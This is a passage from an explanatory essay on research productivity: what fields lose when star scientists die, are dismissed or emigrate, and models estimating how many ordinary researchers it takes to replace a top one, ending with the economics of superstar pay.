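The average collaborator in the 2008 data had accumulated 1.8 times as much weighted output over their career as the median one, so 2.5 average collaborators equal about 4.4 median ones. Even the median collaborator was probably well above the median life scientist, since more than a quarter of collaborators were in the elite group of 10,349.

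These totals leave out the star's own lost work. At death, the stars had published 1.6 times as many papers as their average collaborator, though they were also about eight years older. Adding 1.6 to the 2.5 gives a loss of roughly four average collaborators' output. Adding it to the 3.9 instead would count joint papers twice. The total still leaves out the effect on students, on scientists elsewhere and on people who knew the star only through publications.

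### Outsiders move in

A star's death may also help scientists who never worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) takes its title from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new ideas win when their opponents die. It covers 452 elite life scientists who died while still active in research, about half of them after a long illness.

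To define the stars' fields, the economists took every paper that each star had published as last author in the last five years of life. They used an algorithm in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to list the papers most similar to each one in wording and subject, and counted each list as one subfield. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last author of a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 related articles. The economists compared his subfield with those around other papers that living stars had published in *Science* that year, including one on hepatitis C. In total, they compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

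After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's past co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. The 2008 study found a much smaller fall of 5% to 8%, but it counted everything collaborators published. The 20.7% covers only papers in the star's own subfields, so it includes the effect of collaborators moving to other topics.

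Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield. For every 100 papers expected if the star had lived, collaborators wrote 8.7 instead of 11, and outsiders wrote 96.6 instead of 89. The total therefore rose by about 5%, which matches the economists' direct estimate of 5.2%. That estimate excludes the star's own papers and is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The extra papers by outsiders were unusually influential. The number of outsider papers among the most-cited 1% for their publication year rose by 38%. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by 26%, and the number in the less-cited half barely changed. Most of the outsiders behind the increase had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but used newer ideas from other areas and often did not cite the star.

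Azoulay and colleagues argue that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars do not seem to have kept them out through formal power, since only three of the 452 sat on funding committees and three edited journals in their last five years. After a star died, papers by outsiders rose by about 13% in the subfields of more highly cited stars and by about 4% in those of less cited ones. A star's former collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. Among the more highly cited stars, the increase was about 14% where few or no collaborators had recently served on funding committees. There was no increase where more collaborators had served, but this group was small.

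### A star's net value to a field

These findings suggest that a star's net value to a field is smaller than the collaborators' losses imply. A living star makes some people in the subfield more productive but keeps others away, and those others may have better ideas. Not counting the star's own papers, a subfield produced at least as many papers without its star as with one.

But the outsiders did not publish more papers in total or win more grants after the star died. They shifted their work into the star's subfield, so most or all of the 7.6 extra papers in the example above replaced papers they would have written in other subfields. The new papers were highly cited, but the economists could not tell whether the ones they replaced would have been equally good.

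The years just before a death may also be a poor guide to a whole career. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's influence was already fading. Azoulay and colleagues think stars probably make a positive net contribution over their careers, since they became stars through major achievements. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain, so age alone does not explain the pattern.

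### When ordinary inventors die

Anyone's death can disrupt a team, so a fall in collaborators' output does not by itself show that the person who died was exceptional. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records to study 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger, without selecting them for eminence. They matched each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, and gave the living inventor an imaginary date of death. They then compared the co-inventors of the dead inventors with those of the living ones.

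Eight years after an inventor's death, their co-inventors were earning about 4% less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Most of the loss was in patents they would have filed with the dead inventor, though their other patents also declined. Those who had worked with the inventor more lost more. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn how to work together, and that this knowledge is useless with anyone else, so it is lost when either partner dies, however able that partner was.

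Each dead inventor left about three surviving co-inventors, who each lost 15% of their output on average, so the total loss was about 0.45 of a co-inventor's output. The comparable figure for a star life scientist is 3.9, nearly nine times as much. The whole difference comes from the number of collaborators, 47 compared with three, since each co-inventor lost a larger share of output than each of the stars' collaborators did. The comparison is rough because it mixes patents with papers and a loss after eight years with an average over all the years after a death, but a star's larger total may mainly reflect a larger network. Jaravel and colleagues found that the deaths of unusually successful inventors had important spillovers, but these did not explain the average loss.

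Stars with equal publication records may also differ in how much they help other people. Azoulay and colleagues mention a study by Alexander Oettl, who used the acknowledgements in papers to identify eminent immunologists who were helpful to others. Someone who reads colleagues' drafts and points out a fatal flaw in an experiment gets no credit for it in a count of papers or citations. The fall of 5% to 8% is an average over all stars, so it may combine large losses after the deaths of helpful stars with no loss after the deaths of others.

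### Why deaths cannot give a replacement number

Studies of star scientists' deaths can show whether colleagues depended on the star, which ones did, and whether outsiders had stayed out of the field. They can't show how many ordinary researchers it would take to replace the star, because nobody puts ordinary researchers in the star's place after a death. The university may hire another star, share out the laboratory space or close the group, and the studies do not record which.

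The drop in collaborators' output after a star dies does not show how many ordinary scientists it would take to replace the star. Suppose that two stars die and that in each case 47 collaborators lose 8% of their output. The first ran a laboratory that worked out protein structures, and two ordinary scientists with the same equipment would have worked out just as many. The second was exceptionally good at choosing which questions to study, and even ten ordinary scientists in her post would have missed the important ones. The replacement number is two for the first star and more than ten for the second.

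The total of four average collaborators' worth of output also doesn't show how many scientists it would take to replace the star. Four such scientists might not have been able to write those papers without the star's ideas. But they would bring ideas and help of their own, and if ordinary scientists resemble the inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' data, each would add to collaborators' output too.

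The effects of a star's death are also a poor measure of what the star had already contributed. Collaborators keep the methods they learned and the ideas they have published, so they lose less when the star dies than they gained over the years. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they could think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would show how a field would have developed if the star had never worked in it.

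Paper counts also do not show whether a discovery was lost or only delayed. A star's death set the field back three years if a rival would have made the same discovery by then, but far more if nobody else would have thought of it for decades, even if the number of papers in the field never fell.

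## What happens when a country or department loses many top scientists?

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the German civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and the universities lost about 15% of their researchers within two years. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals to study what else a university loses when it loses its best scientists. When one star dies, most of the people around them stay, but some German departments lost more than half of their professors at once, while others lost nobody.

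### Whom German mathematics lost

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, counted 224 mathematicians with the right to teach at German universities at the beginning of 1933. By the end of 1934, 41 of them (18%) had left. They were seven years younger on average than those who stayed and had published about twice as many papers a year in leading journals, with four times the output when weighted by citations. The 41 had produced 31% of the whole group's papers and 47% of its citation-weighted output.

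Matching the citation-weighted output of these 41 people would have taken about 164 mathematicians with the average output of those who stayed, and Germany had only 183 left. This calculation only rescales recorded output, so it does not show that 164 ordinary mathematicians could have proved the same theorems. It may also exaggerate the gap, because Waldinger counted citations over 50 years, and some of the émigrés became more famous abroad.

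Göttingen, the leading department, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, and Berlin lost 5 of 13. At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there without Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more.

But the government did not choose people by their ability. In a department whose four professors score 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3. It falls to 1 if the best professor leaves and rises to 3.7 if one of the others does. In ten of the 18 departments that lost mathematicians, the average rose.

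Most of the posts stayed empty for years because few suitable people were without a job and appointments were slow. The state had also put many of the dismissed professors into early retirement and did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair. The dismissals therefore show the effect of losing a scientist without replacing them, which is usually worse than replacing them with someone ordinary.

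### Doctoral students

Students at good departments do well partly because good students choose those departments. The dismissals changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to the students, so Waldinger could separate the effect of a department's quality from the effect of its students' ability. He followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citation-weighted output before the dismissals, then compared how students' results changed in departments that the dismissals had affected differently.

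| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Ever received a citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is slightly more than half the average, which is very large for something a student experiences for only a few years. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis would harm a student even if the supervisor were mediocre. Students in the ten departments where average quality rose also lost professors, which helps to separate this disruption from the effect of quality. Excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, did not change the results.

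### Colleagues who stayed

Professors who stayed in Germany did not become less productive when their department lost good scientists. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) covers the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Output per remaining scientist followed similar trends in departments with many dismissals and departments with none, including when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same speciality, such as theoretical physics. The version published in 2012 reports that even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of those around them.

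Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it more. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a comparison. Output fell only for scientists who had published with the lost co-author in the previous four years. This may be one reason why the deaths of star life scientists reduced their collaborators' output less, since many of those partnerships had ended years earlier.

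Many of these co-authors worked at other universities and kept in touch by letter. In another summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's explanation is that professors have a professional network outside their university, while young researchers do not yet have one. For example, a doctoral student in Göttingen depended on the people there, but an established physicist at the same university might have relied more on someone in Munich.

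When a top scientist leaves, a department can lose much of its output even if everyone who remains publishes as much as before. Suppose one of ten physicists writes ten papers a year and the others write two each. If the most productive one leaves, the department's total falls from 28 to 18, or by 36%.

The data on colleagues also end in 1938, five years after most of the dismissals. Collaborators of stars who died took three or four years to show a clear loss, so any slow decline among colleagues in Germany might have been hard to detect by 1938.

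### Scientists compared with buildings

Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings, which allowed *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

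Losing scientists and losing buildings are not quite equivalent. In mathematics, the 18% who left had produced 47% of the citation-weighted output, so losing 10% of staff typically removed about a quarter of the output. Bombing was not concentrated on the best laboratories in the same way. If it had been, the gap between the effects of the two losses might have been smaller.

Losing star scientists did particular damage. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) cites evidence that stars attract other good scientists to their universities. A department can rebuild a bombed laboratory within a few years, but losing its stars makes it harder to hire good successors, and those successors then attract fewer good people.

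Equipment may matter more than the bombing suggests. The Max Planck Institute's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials produced substantially less, and their output stayed lower.

### Losing the best work but not the people

Top scientists help others partly through their published work, which people can read without meeting them. The First World War interrupted access to this work. Journals arrived late, conferences stopped, and the Allies boycotted German and Austrian scientists after the war. Iaria and colleagues estimate that citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% compared with citations to research from home.

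Before the First World War, American biochemists relied on leading research from countries that later fought on the other side, while American biologists relied more on leading research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Iaria and colleagues checked obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die in the war than other scientists.

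When scientists were cut off from foreign papers, those who had relied on the most-cited 1% lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or top 5%. They also produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations. Scientists still had enough ordinary papers from home, but these did not make up for losing the best foreign ones.

Scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as those below the median. Iaria and colleagues interpret this as a sign that good scientists make more use of the best research, but the same percentage loss for everyone could give a similar result, because productive scientists had more output to lose. If productivity is lognormal with σ = 1, the top half of scientists produce about five times as much as the bottom half, and with σ = 1.5 about 14 times as much.

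### Émigré chemists in the United States

More of the dismissed German scientists settled in the United States than in any other country. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies how their arrival affected American chemistry. It focuses on chemistry because chemists patent much of what they discover, whereas the government often classified physics research (*Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says*, 2014).

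Economists compared American inventors' patents in the research fields of German-Jewish émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also predicted the émigrés' fields from the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists. The Nazis' choice of whom to dismiss had nothing to do with the prospects of American industry, and this method also showed a substantial increase. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), patenting in these fields remained high into the 1950s.

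Records of more than 500,000 inventors show that the émigrés attracted new researchers to their fields but did not make the inventors already there more productive. Some of the new researchers would probably have invented something in another field, so total American invention may have risen by much less than the 31% increase in the émigrés' fields.

### Soviet mathematicians and a limited number of posts

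When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of the main study, Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive, more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write papers that became major successes.

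American mathematicians as a group produced less than before, and the émigrés' papers made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. The effects in each country depended on how many émigrés it received and how closely its mathematicians were connected to the world market for publications.

Mathematicians need journal space to publish, and they usually need a university post to do research for a living. Suppose that journals print the best 100 papers they receive each year, all by Americans. Émigrés then submit ten excellent papers worth 5 points each, and the editors drop the ten weakest, worth 1 point each. Mathematics gains 40 points instead of 50, because it loses the weaker papers. The number of papers published stays at 100, and the number by Americans falls to 90.

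The total barely grew, so added talent may have achieved little. But it may also have achieved a lot that paper counts could not show, because the number of journal pages hardly changed. Counts of "major successes" have a similar problem if success is defined by rank, because only 1% of papers can be in the top 1%.

Displacement can also cause losses. If a university hires an émigré instead of a young American, and the American leaves research, the émigré's net contribution to mathematics is their own discoveries minus those the American would have made.

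### Why newcomers helped chemistry more than mathematics

The results for chemistry and mathematics are less contradictory than they look. Researchers already working on the newcomers' subjects did not become more productive in either case. But new people entered the émigré chemists' fields, while some mathematicians left the fields they shared with the newcomers. Patent offices don't limit the number of inventions they accept, and chemical companies could hire more chemists if they expected a profit. But universities had little reason to create extra mathematics posts just because excellent candidates had arrived.

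Iaria and colleagues cite later work by Borjas and Doran (2015) as evidence that stars help their co-authors but not others in the same department, which is also what Waldinger found in Germany. Co-authors receive ideas and help from the star, while other colleagues may receive little and have to compete with the star for money and posts.

A university's number of posts is nearly fixed in any one year but can change over 30 years, so an influx of talent may do more good in the long run than in its first decade. The harm from losing scientists can also grow over time, because worse training in 1934 affects discoveries in the 1950s. Even so, Waldinger notes that, according to careful quantitative research, the dismissals explain only a small part of the shift in scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

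### A modern research laboratory

Dozens of people in a modern industrial laboratory may work on the same product, so they are more like co-authors than like professors in a 1930s German university department, who could work on unrelated problems. The 13% to 16.5% losses among co-authors are therefore a better guide to what happens when a key person leaves such a laboratory than the lack of any effect on department colleagues. The results for doctoral students probably also apply to junior staff who learn mainly from senior people in the same laboratory.

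The duration of the German losses is a less reliable guide for a company. A company that loses one researcher can usually advertise the job the next day, without waiting for a government to settle a pension. Its position would be closer to Göttingen's if a whole team left together, or if the best candidates had been applying to work with the person who left.

How much a company gains from hiring an excellent researcher depends mainly on what limits its research. If experiments need scarce equipment or computing time, the newcomer can use it only by taking it from someone else. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and gives ten to the newcomer. If the newcomer's experiments are worth three times as much as the ones they replace, the laboratory's output rises by 20%. If it can also buy enough equipment for ten more experiments, so that nobody else has to give any up, its output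 rises by 30%. Scarce equipment therefore limits the gain from a newcomer, as scarce journal pages did in mathematics.

Secrecy is another difference. Scientists who fled Germany kept publishing, so their former colleagues could still read their work, at least until the war. A researcher who joins a competitor may publish nothing, in which case the old laboratory loses access to their best ideas as well as their help, much as American biochemists lost access to German research in 1914.

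## Can several ordinary researchers replace one top researcher?

No study of deaths, dismissals or migration has compared a top scientist with a group of ordinary ones doing the same job. One can still calculate a replacement number from the top-to-median ratio, but the result depends heavily on how several people's contributions combine.

If productivity is lognormal with σ = 0.42, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as productive as the median. Matching her takes about four median researchers if their contributions add up, 14 if each extra person helps less than the last, and anywhere from seven to more than 150 if only the best idea counts. If every step of a project has to succeed, matching her may be impossible however many people work on it. These figures are illustrative calculations, and nobody has measured them. In the formulas below, r is the top-to-median ratio and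 N is the replacement number.

### When contributions add up

Suppose a laboratory has to measure the melting points of thousands of compounds. A median chemist measures 10 a day and the best chemist measures 37, so 3.7 median chemists do the same work as the best one:

N = r

This rule holds if the work splits into separate pieces, nobody has to wait for anyone else, and each extra chemist has the same equipment.

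Most projects include some work that a group cannot share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper about people working with AI systems, draws on Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much such work limits the speedup from sharing the rest. Suppose a project would take one median researcher ten days, and a group can share nine days of that work. The best researcher finishes the whole project in 2.7 days. A group of median researchers needs one day for the indivisible part, which leaves 1.7 days for the rest. Matching her therefore takes 9 ÷ 1.7, or 5.3 people. If two of the ten days are indivisible, matching her takes about 11 people. If three are, no group can keep up, because the indivisible part alone takes longer than her whole project.

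A laboratory with many projects can avoid this limit by giving each median researcher a whole project. Together, 3.7 of them will finish as many projects a year as the best researcher, although each project will take longer. A laboratory that wants many results therefore needs fewer median researchers to replace the best one than a laboratory racing to get a particular result.

### When each extra person helps less

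People in the same field often try the same thing. Economists call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect, and they usually model it by raising the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda) that is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, four researchers produce only twice as much as one, and nine produce three times as much. If quality multiplies the result, then

output = quality × N^λ

A median researcher has a quality of 1, so N of them produce N^0.5, while one top researcher produces r. Setting the two equal gives N = r², so when r = 3.7, about 14 median researchers match one top researcher. For values of λ other than 0.5, N = r^(1/λ).

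Economists disagree on λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates because they varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technological progress, uses λ = 0.75, which would reduce the replacement number from 14 to 5.7. But it suggests that a growing population of researchers might share out the most easily divided tasks first. λ would then fall as the group grew, and the formula would underestimate the replacement number for large groups.

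Larger groups also spend more time communicating. Four people form six pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 14 people form 91.

The replacement number is r² only if diminishing returns don't apply to quality. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economic model of AI research, applies the power λ to the combined total of labour and computing power. Someone who did everything twice as fast would count as two people in that total and face the same diminishing returns as two people. If r measured speed, the replacement number would therefore be r rather than r², whatever the value of λ. A researcher who runs the same kind of experiment 3.7 times as fast as the median may be worth about four colleagues, while one whose experiments are each 3.7 times as valuable may be worth about 14.

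*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this trade-off with a single parameter, γ. Effective AI labour is the number of AI researchers multiplied by their capability to the power γ. If r measured capability, the replacement number would be r^γ, so γ = 1 would give 3.7 and γ = 2 would give 14. The paper lists γ among the quantities that need better data.

### When only the best idea counts

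Sometimes a group needs only one good idea. Suppose each researcher proposes one idea, and its quality varies by luck around that person's own median. Suppose this variation is lognormal with a log spread of s, and the top researcher's median idea is 3.7 times as good as a median researcher's. The replacement number is how many median researchers it takes for the best of their ideas to have an even chance of at least matching the top researcher's median idea.

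On a logarithmic scale, the top researcher's typical idea is ln 3.7, or 1.31, above a median researcher's. If s = 1, that is 1.31 standard deviations, and the bell curve gives a median researcher a 9.5% chance of doing at least as well. The chance that N median researchers all fall short is (1 − 0.095)^N. Setting this to 50% gives

N = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − 0.095) ≈ 7

If s = 0.5, the same idea is 2.62 standard deviations above the median researcher's, so the chance of matching it falls to 0.44% and N rises to 156. Ordinary researchers whose ideas vary less in quality are less likely to have a brilliant one.

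Sinatra and colleagues' estimate of the luck in a paper's citations implies a log spread of 0.96. With that spread, it would take about seven ordinary researchers to replace a top one. But citations also depend on fashion and on where a paper appears. If ideas vary less than their citations do, the true number is higher.

The top researcher has lucky ideas too, which matters more when everyone has many ideas. If each person has ten, the median researchers have to match the best of the top researcher's ten, and the replacement number rises from 7 to 28 with s = 1 and from 156 to about 3,600 with s = 0.5. Now suppose ideas follow the power law that Petersen and colleagues found for highly cited papers, in which about a quarter of the papers remain each time the citation threshold doubles. A top researcher then has r² times as many outstanding ideas as a median one, so the replacement number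 is about 14 however many ideas people have.

A laboratory also has to identify the best idea, which may mean paying to test the others. If it can afford only one test and picks an idea at random, it gains nothing from having seven median researchers instead of one. If its early judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with how good the ideas turn out to be, and it pursues only the idea that looks best, then with s = 1 it would need about 140 median researchers instead of seven to match one top researcher. If it tests every idea at $1 million each, testing the seven researchers' ideas costs $7 million, compared with $1 million for the top researcher's.

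These calculations assume that people have their ideas independently. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help if they all get insights from the same two experiments. But if each got insights from two experiments at random, a pair of them would cover 3.6 of the ten on average, more than the superstar's three. Real colleagues are probably somewhere in between, since they have read many of the same papers but do not think identically.

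Epoch AI also mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares research to picking apples. Researchers find new ideas at a rate proportional to the number still within reach. If the first researcher finds 20% of the reachable ideas, the second finds another 16%, and ten find 89% between them. If only a top researcher can reach some ideas, no number of ordinary researchers will find them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar limit for automated research, in which more labour brings a laboratory closer to the limit but only greater capability raises it.

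### When every step has to succeed

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the rubber seals known as O-rings, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's value that survives their step on average. With n steps,

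expected value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × value if every step is perfect

Ten workers who each preserve 99% of a product's value at their own step together preserve 90% of it, while ten who each preserve 90% together preserve only 35%. Kremer assumes that an employer cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones at the same step, citing chefs, advertising copywriters and quarterbacks as examples.

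Suppose the hardest step of a research project succeeds 92.5% of the time when the top researcher does it and 25% of the time when a median researcher does, a ratio of 3.7. If everyone else does their part perfectly, the whole project succeeds at the same rates. Adding median researchers to the other steps would not raise these rates, and two people cannot perform one delicate operation at once.

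However, Kremer allows firms to copy the whole process. On average, 3.7 complete teams without the top researcher would have as many successes as one team with her. With teams of ten, 37 ordinary people would replace nine ordinary people and one top researcher, so she is worth 28 ordinary ones. Even this substitution works only if several successes are worth more than one and the laboratory can pay for several attempts at the whole project.

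Fewer ordinary researchers are needed if people can see a mistake and try again. If a median researcher has a 25% chance of succeeding at the hard step, nine independent attempts have a 92.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁹). Kremer discusses backup workers, such as a second pilot, and suggests that letting firms choose how many people to put on a task might connect his model to one in which quantity replaces quality.

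Shockley multiplied the abilities of one person, while Kremer multiplied the skills of different people. If Shockley's eight abilities can be divided among different people, eight specialists, each 50% better than the median at just one ability, might do equally good work on a shared project as a scientist who is 50% better at all eight and therefore 26 times as productive. This depends on passing the project from one person to the next, which is easier for some abilities, such as writing up a result, than for others, such as knowing when to stop.

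The table gives the replacement number under each rule for three top-to-median ratios. For the best-idea rule, p is the chance that one median researcher's idea is at least as good as the top researcher's typical idea.

| How contributions combine | Formula for N | r = 2 | r = 3.7 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | r | 2 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Extra people help less (λ = 0.5) | r² | 4 | 14 | 100 |
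| Only the best idea counts (s = 1) | ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) | 2.5 | 7 | 65 |
| Only the best idea counts (s = 0.5) | ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) | 8 | 156 | about 340,000 |
| Every step must succeed, with one attempt | None | No number | No number | No number |

### What the records of teams show

Teams now produce most of the best-known research. *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. In 1955, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers, and by 2000 they received 2.1 times as many.

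Citation counts fit the rule that extra people help less and less. Two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s, so they received fewer citations per author. If citations grow as the number of authors raised to a power λ, these ratios imply λ = 0.38 and λ = 0.80. Replacing a researcher who is r = 3.7 times as productive as an ordinary one would then take about 32 ordinary researchers with the 1950s value and 5 with the 1990s value. But these ratios may not show the effect of adding people, because stronger scientists or better-funded projects may be more likely to involve teams.

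In the most recent years of the data, team papers were also 6.3 times as likely as solo papers to receive at least 1,000 citations. If each member of a team had an independent chance of a brilliant idea, a team of four would be at most four times as likely as a solo researcher to have one. Unless the most-cited papers came from much larger teams, something else must have helped, such as combining different skills, having more money or attracting better scientists.

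Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, examined how a team's impact depends on its stronger and weaker members. They followed people through 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents, estimated each person's citation impact from their work with different partners, and looked for the kind of average of the members' impact that best predicted the team's. It was usually close to the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to lower values than the ordinary average does.

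For example, if two scientists have individual scores of 10 and 2, their ordinary average is 6 and their harmonic mean is 3.3. Replacing the weaker scientist with one who scores 4 raises the harmonic mean to 5.7, while replacing the stronger one with someone who scores 20 raises it only to 3.6.

Adding more median scientists to a paper does not raise this average, because the average of equal scores is the same however many there are. The only gain comes from the team advantage, which Ahmadpoor and Jones found to be substantial. With an advantage of 2.1, as in the raw comparison for 2000, a median team's paper would match a top scientist's solo paper if r were 2.1, but not if r were 3.7. The top scientist could also work in a team. A group of median scientists might still write more papers in total.

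The harmonic mean may exaggerate how much weaker members hold a team back. The junior author with the lower score may have done most of the work, so the paper's impact would reflect that person's ability. A professor may also give minor problems to new students and keep the important ones for experienced colleagues. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that scientists tend to work with others of similar impact. Kremer's model predicts this, because a skilled worker is worth most to a team that makes few other mistakes. But people with similar records also tend to work in the same departments and meet at the same conferences, which could explain the finding too.

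Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same family of averages to the tasks within a research project. Changing one parameter moves the average from the ordinary mean, through the harmonic mean, to the minimum, where the worst task alone determines the result. Jones assumes that weak tasks hold back strong ones in research, but treats the size of this effect as something to measure separately for each field.

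### Does science advance by its best results?

On his blog Experimental History, Adam Mastroianni distinguishes between weak-link problems, in which quality depends on the worst part, and strong-link problems, in which it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one contaminated product can kill, while music is a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) equates weak-link production with Kremer's O-ring model.

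Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem, meaning that its progress depends on its best work. In his view, bad work hardly matters in the long run because scientists drop theories such as phlogiston and the earth-centred universe and keep better ones. Evidence from the First World War partly supports him, since scientists suffered most from losing access to the best 1% of foreign papers. But the most-cited 1% of papers receive only about a quarter of citations, so scientists also use a great deal of other work.

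Some of Mastroianni's readers object that much research answers small practical questions, for which average quality matters. One has a doctor friend who complains that the research behind some common prescriptions is weak despite hundreds of papers on those drugs. Another accepts that discovery is a strong-link problem but argues that getting everyone to believe the right things is a weak-link one. Mastroianni acknowledges that bad ideas can use up resources and mislead people for a while.

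Ordinary researchers can matter even if only the best results do. Suppose that ten scientists in a field of 1,000 are each 3.7 times as good as the other 990, and that the quality of ideas follows the power law above. Each of the ten is then about 14 times as likely as an ordinary scientist to have the field's best idea. But there are so many ordinary scientists that one of them has it about 88% of the time. A field that depends on rare successes can therefore do without any particular top scientist, as long as it can support hundreds of others and recognise their best ideas.

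*a model of strong link science and peer review*, a response to Mastroianni, points out that judging a project's quality in advance is much easier than predicting its impact. This weakens the case for replacing a top researcher with many ordinary ones, because the group's best idea may not stand out until someone has spent a lot of money on it.

### Different rules for different kinds of work

One project can involve all four rules. In drug research, measuring how thousands of compounds behave in a standard test is additive work, so four median chemists can replace a top one. Returns diminish when several groups try to improve the same compound, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Choosing which biological mechanism to target depends mainly on the best suggestion. A large clinical trial resembles the O-ring model, since a serious mistake in the dose, the choice of patients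 or the analysis can waste the trial.

The number of ordinary researchers needed to replace a top one depends on how she spends her time. If she mostly runs standard tests, four colleagues can take over. If she chooses which mechanism to pursue, replacing her may take seven people or 150, as well as the money to test their suggestions. A good record in one kind of work may also be a poor predictor of success in the other, so a single top-to-median ratio can be too high for one part of her job and too low for another.

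Laboratories can get more from top researchers by giving them the steps where mistakes waste the most work. In a version of Kremer's model in which workers complete steps in sequence and discard failures, the most skilled people work on the last steps, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. A laboratory that works this way needs fewer top researchers, but each is harder to replace, because they do the work that their ordinary colleagues can't.

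## Why can pay differ far more than ability?

A laboratory might pay one researcher fifty times as much as another because she is fifty times as productive, or because she is slightly better at work where small improvements are worth a great deal of money. Economists studying entertainers and chief executives worked out how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, and their reasoning also applies to AI laboratories.

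### Small differences in a large market

In his 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*, the economist Sherwin Rosen noted that top performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most of the audience, in the Minneapolis Fed's summary, would struggle to tell the two apart. He explained that this happens because one performance can reach a huge number of people, and because several mediocre performances do not make up for one good one.

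Suppose a million people each want one recording of a violin concerto. They would pay $10.10 for the best violinist's version and $10 for the runner-up's, a difference of 1%, and extra copies cost nothing to make. At equal prices, everyone buys the better one. Even if the runner-up gives her recording away, the best violinist can still charge 10 cents and earn $100,000. With 100 million listeners, he would earn $10 million for the same performance. A plumber who is 1% better than her competitors can visit only so many houses a year, so she earns perhaps 1% more.

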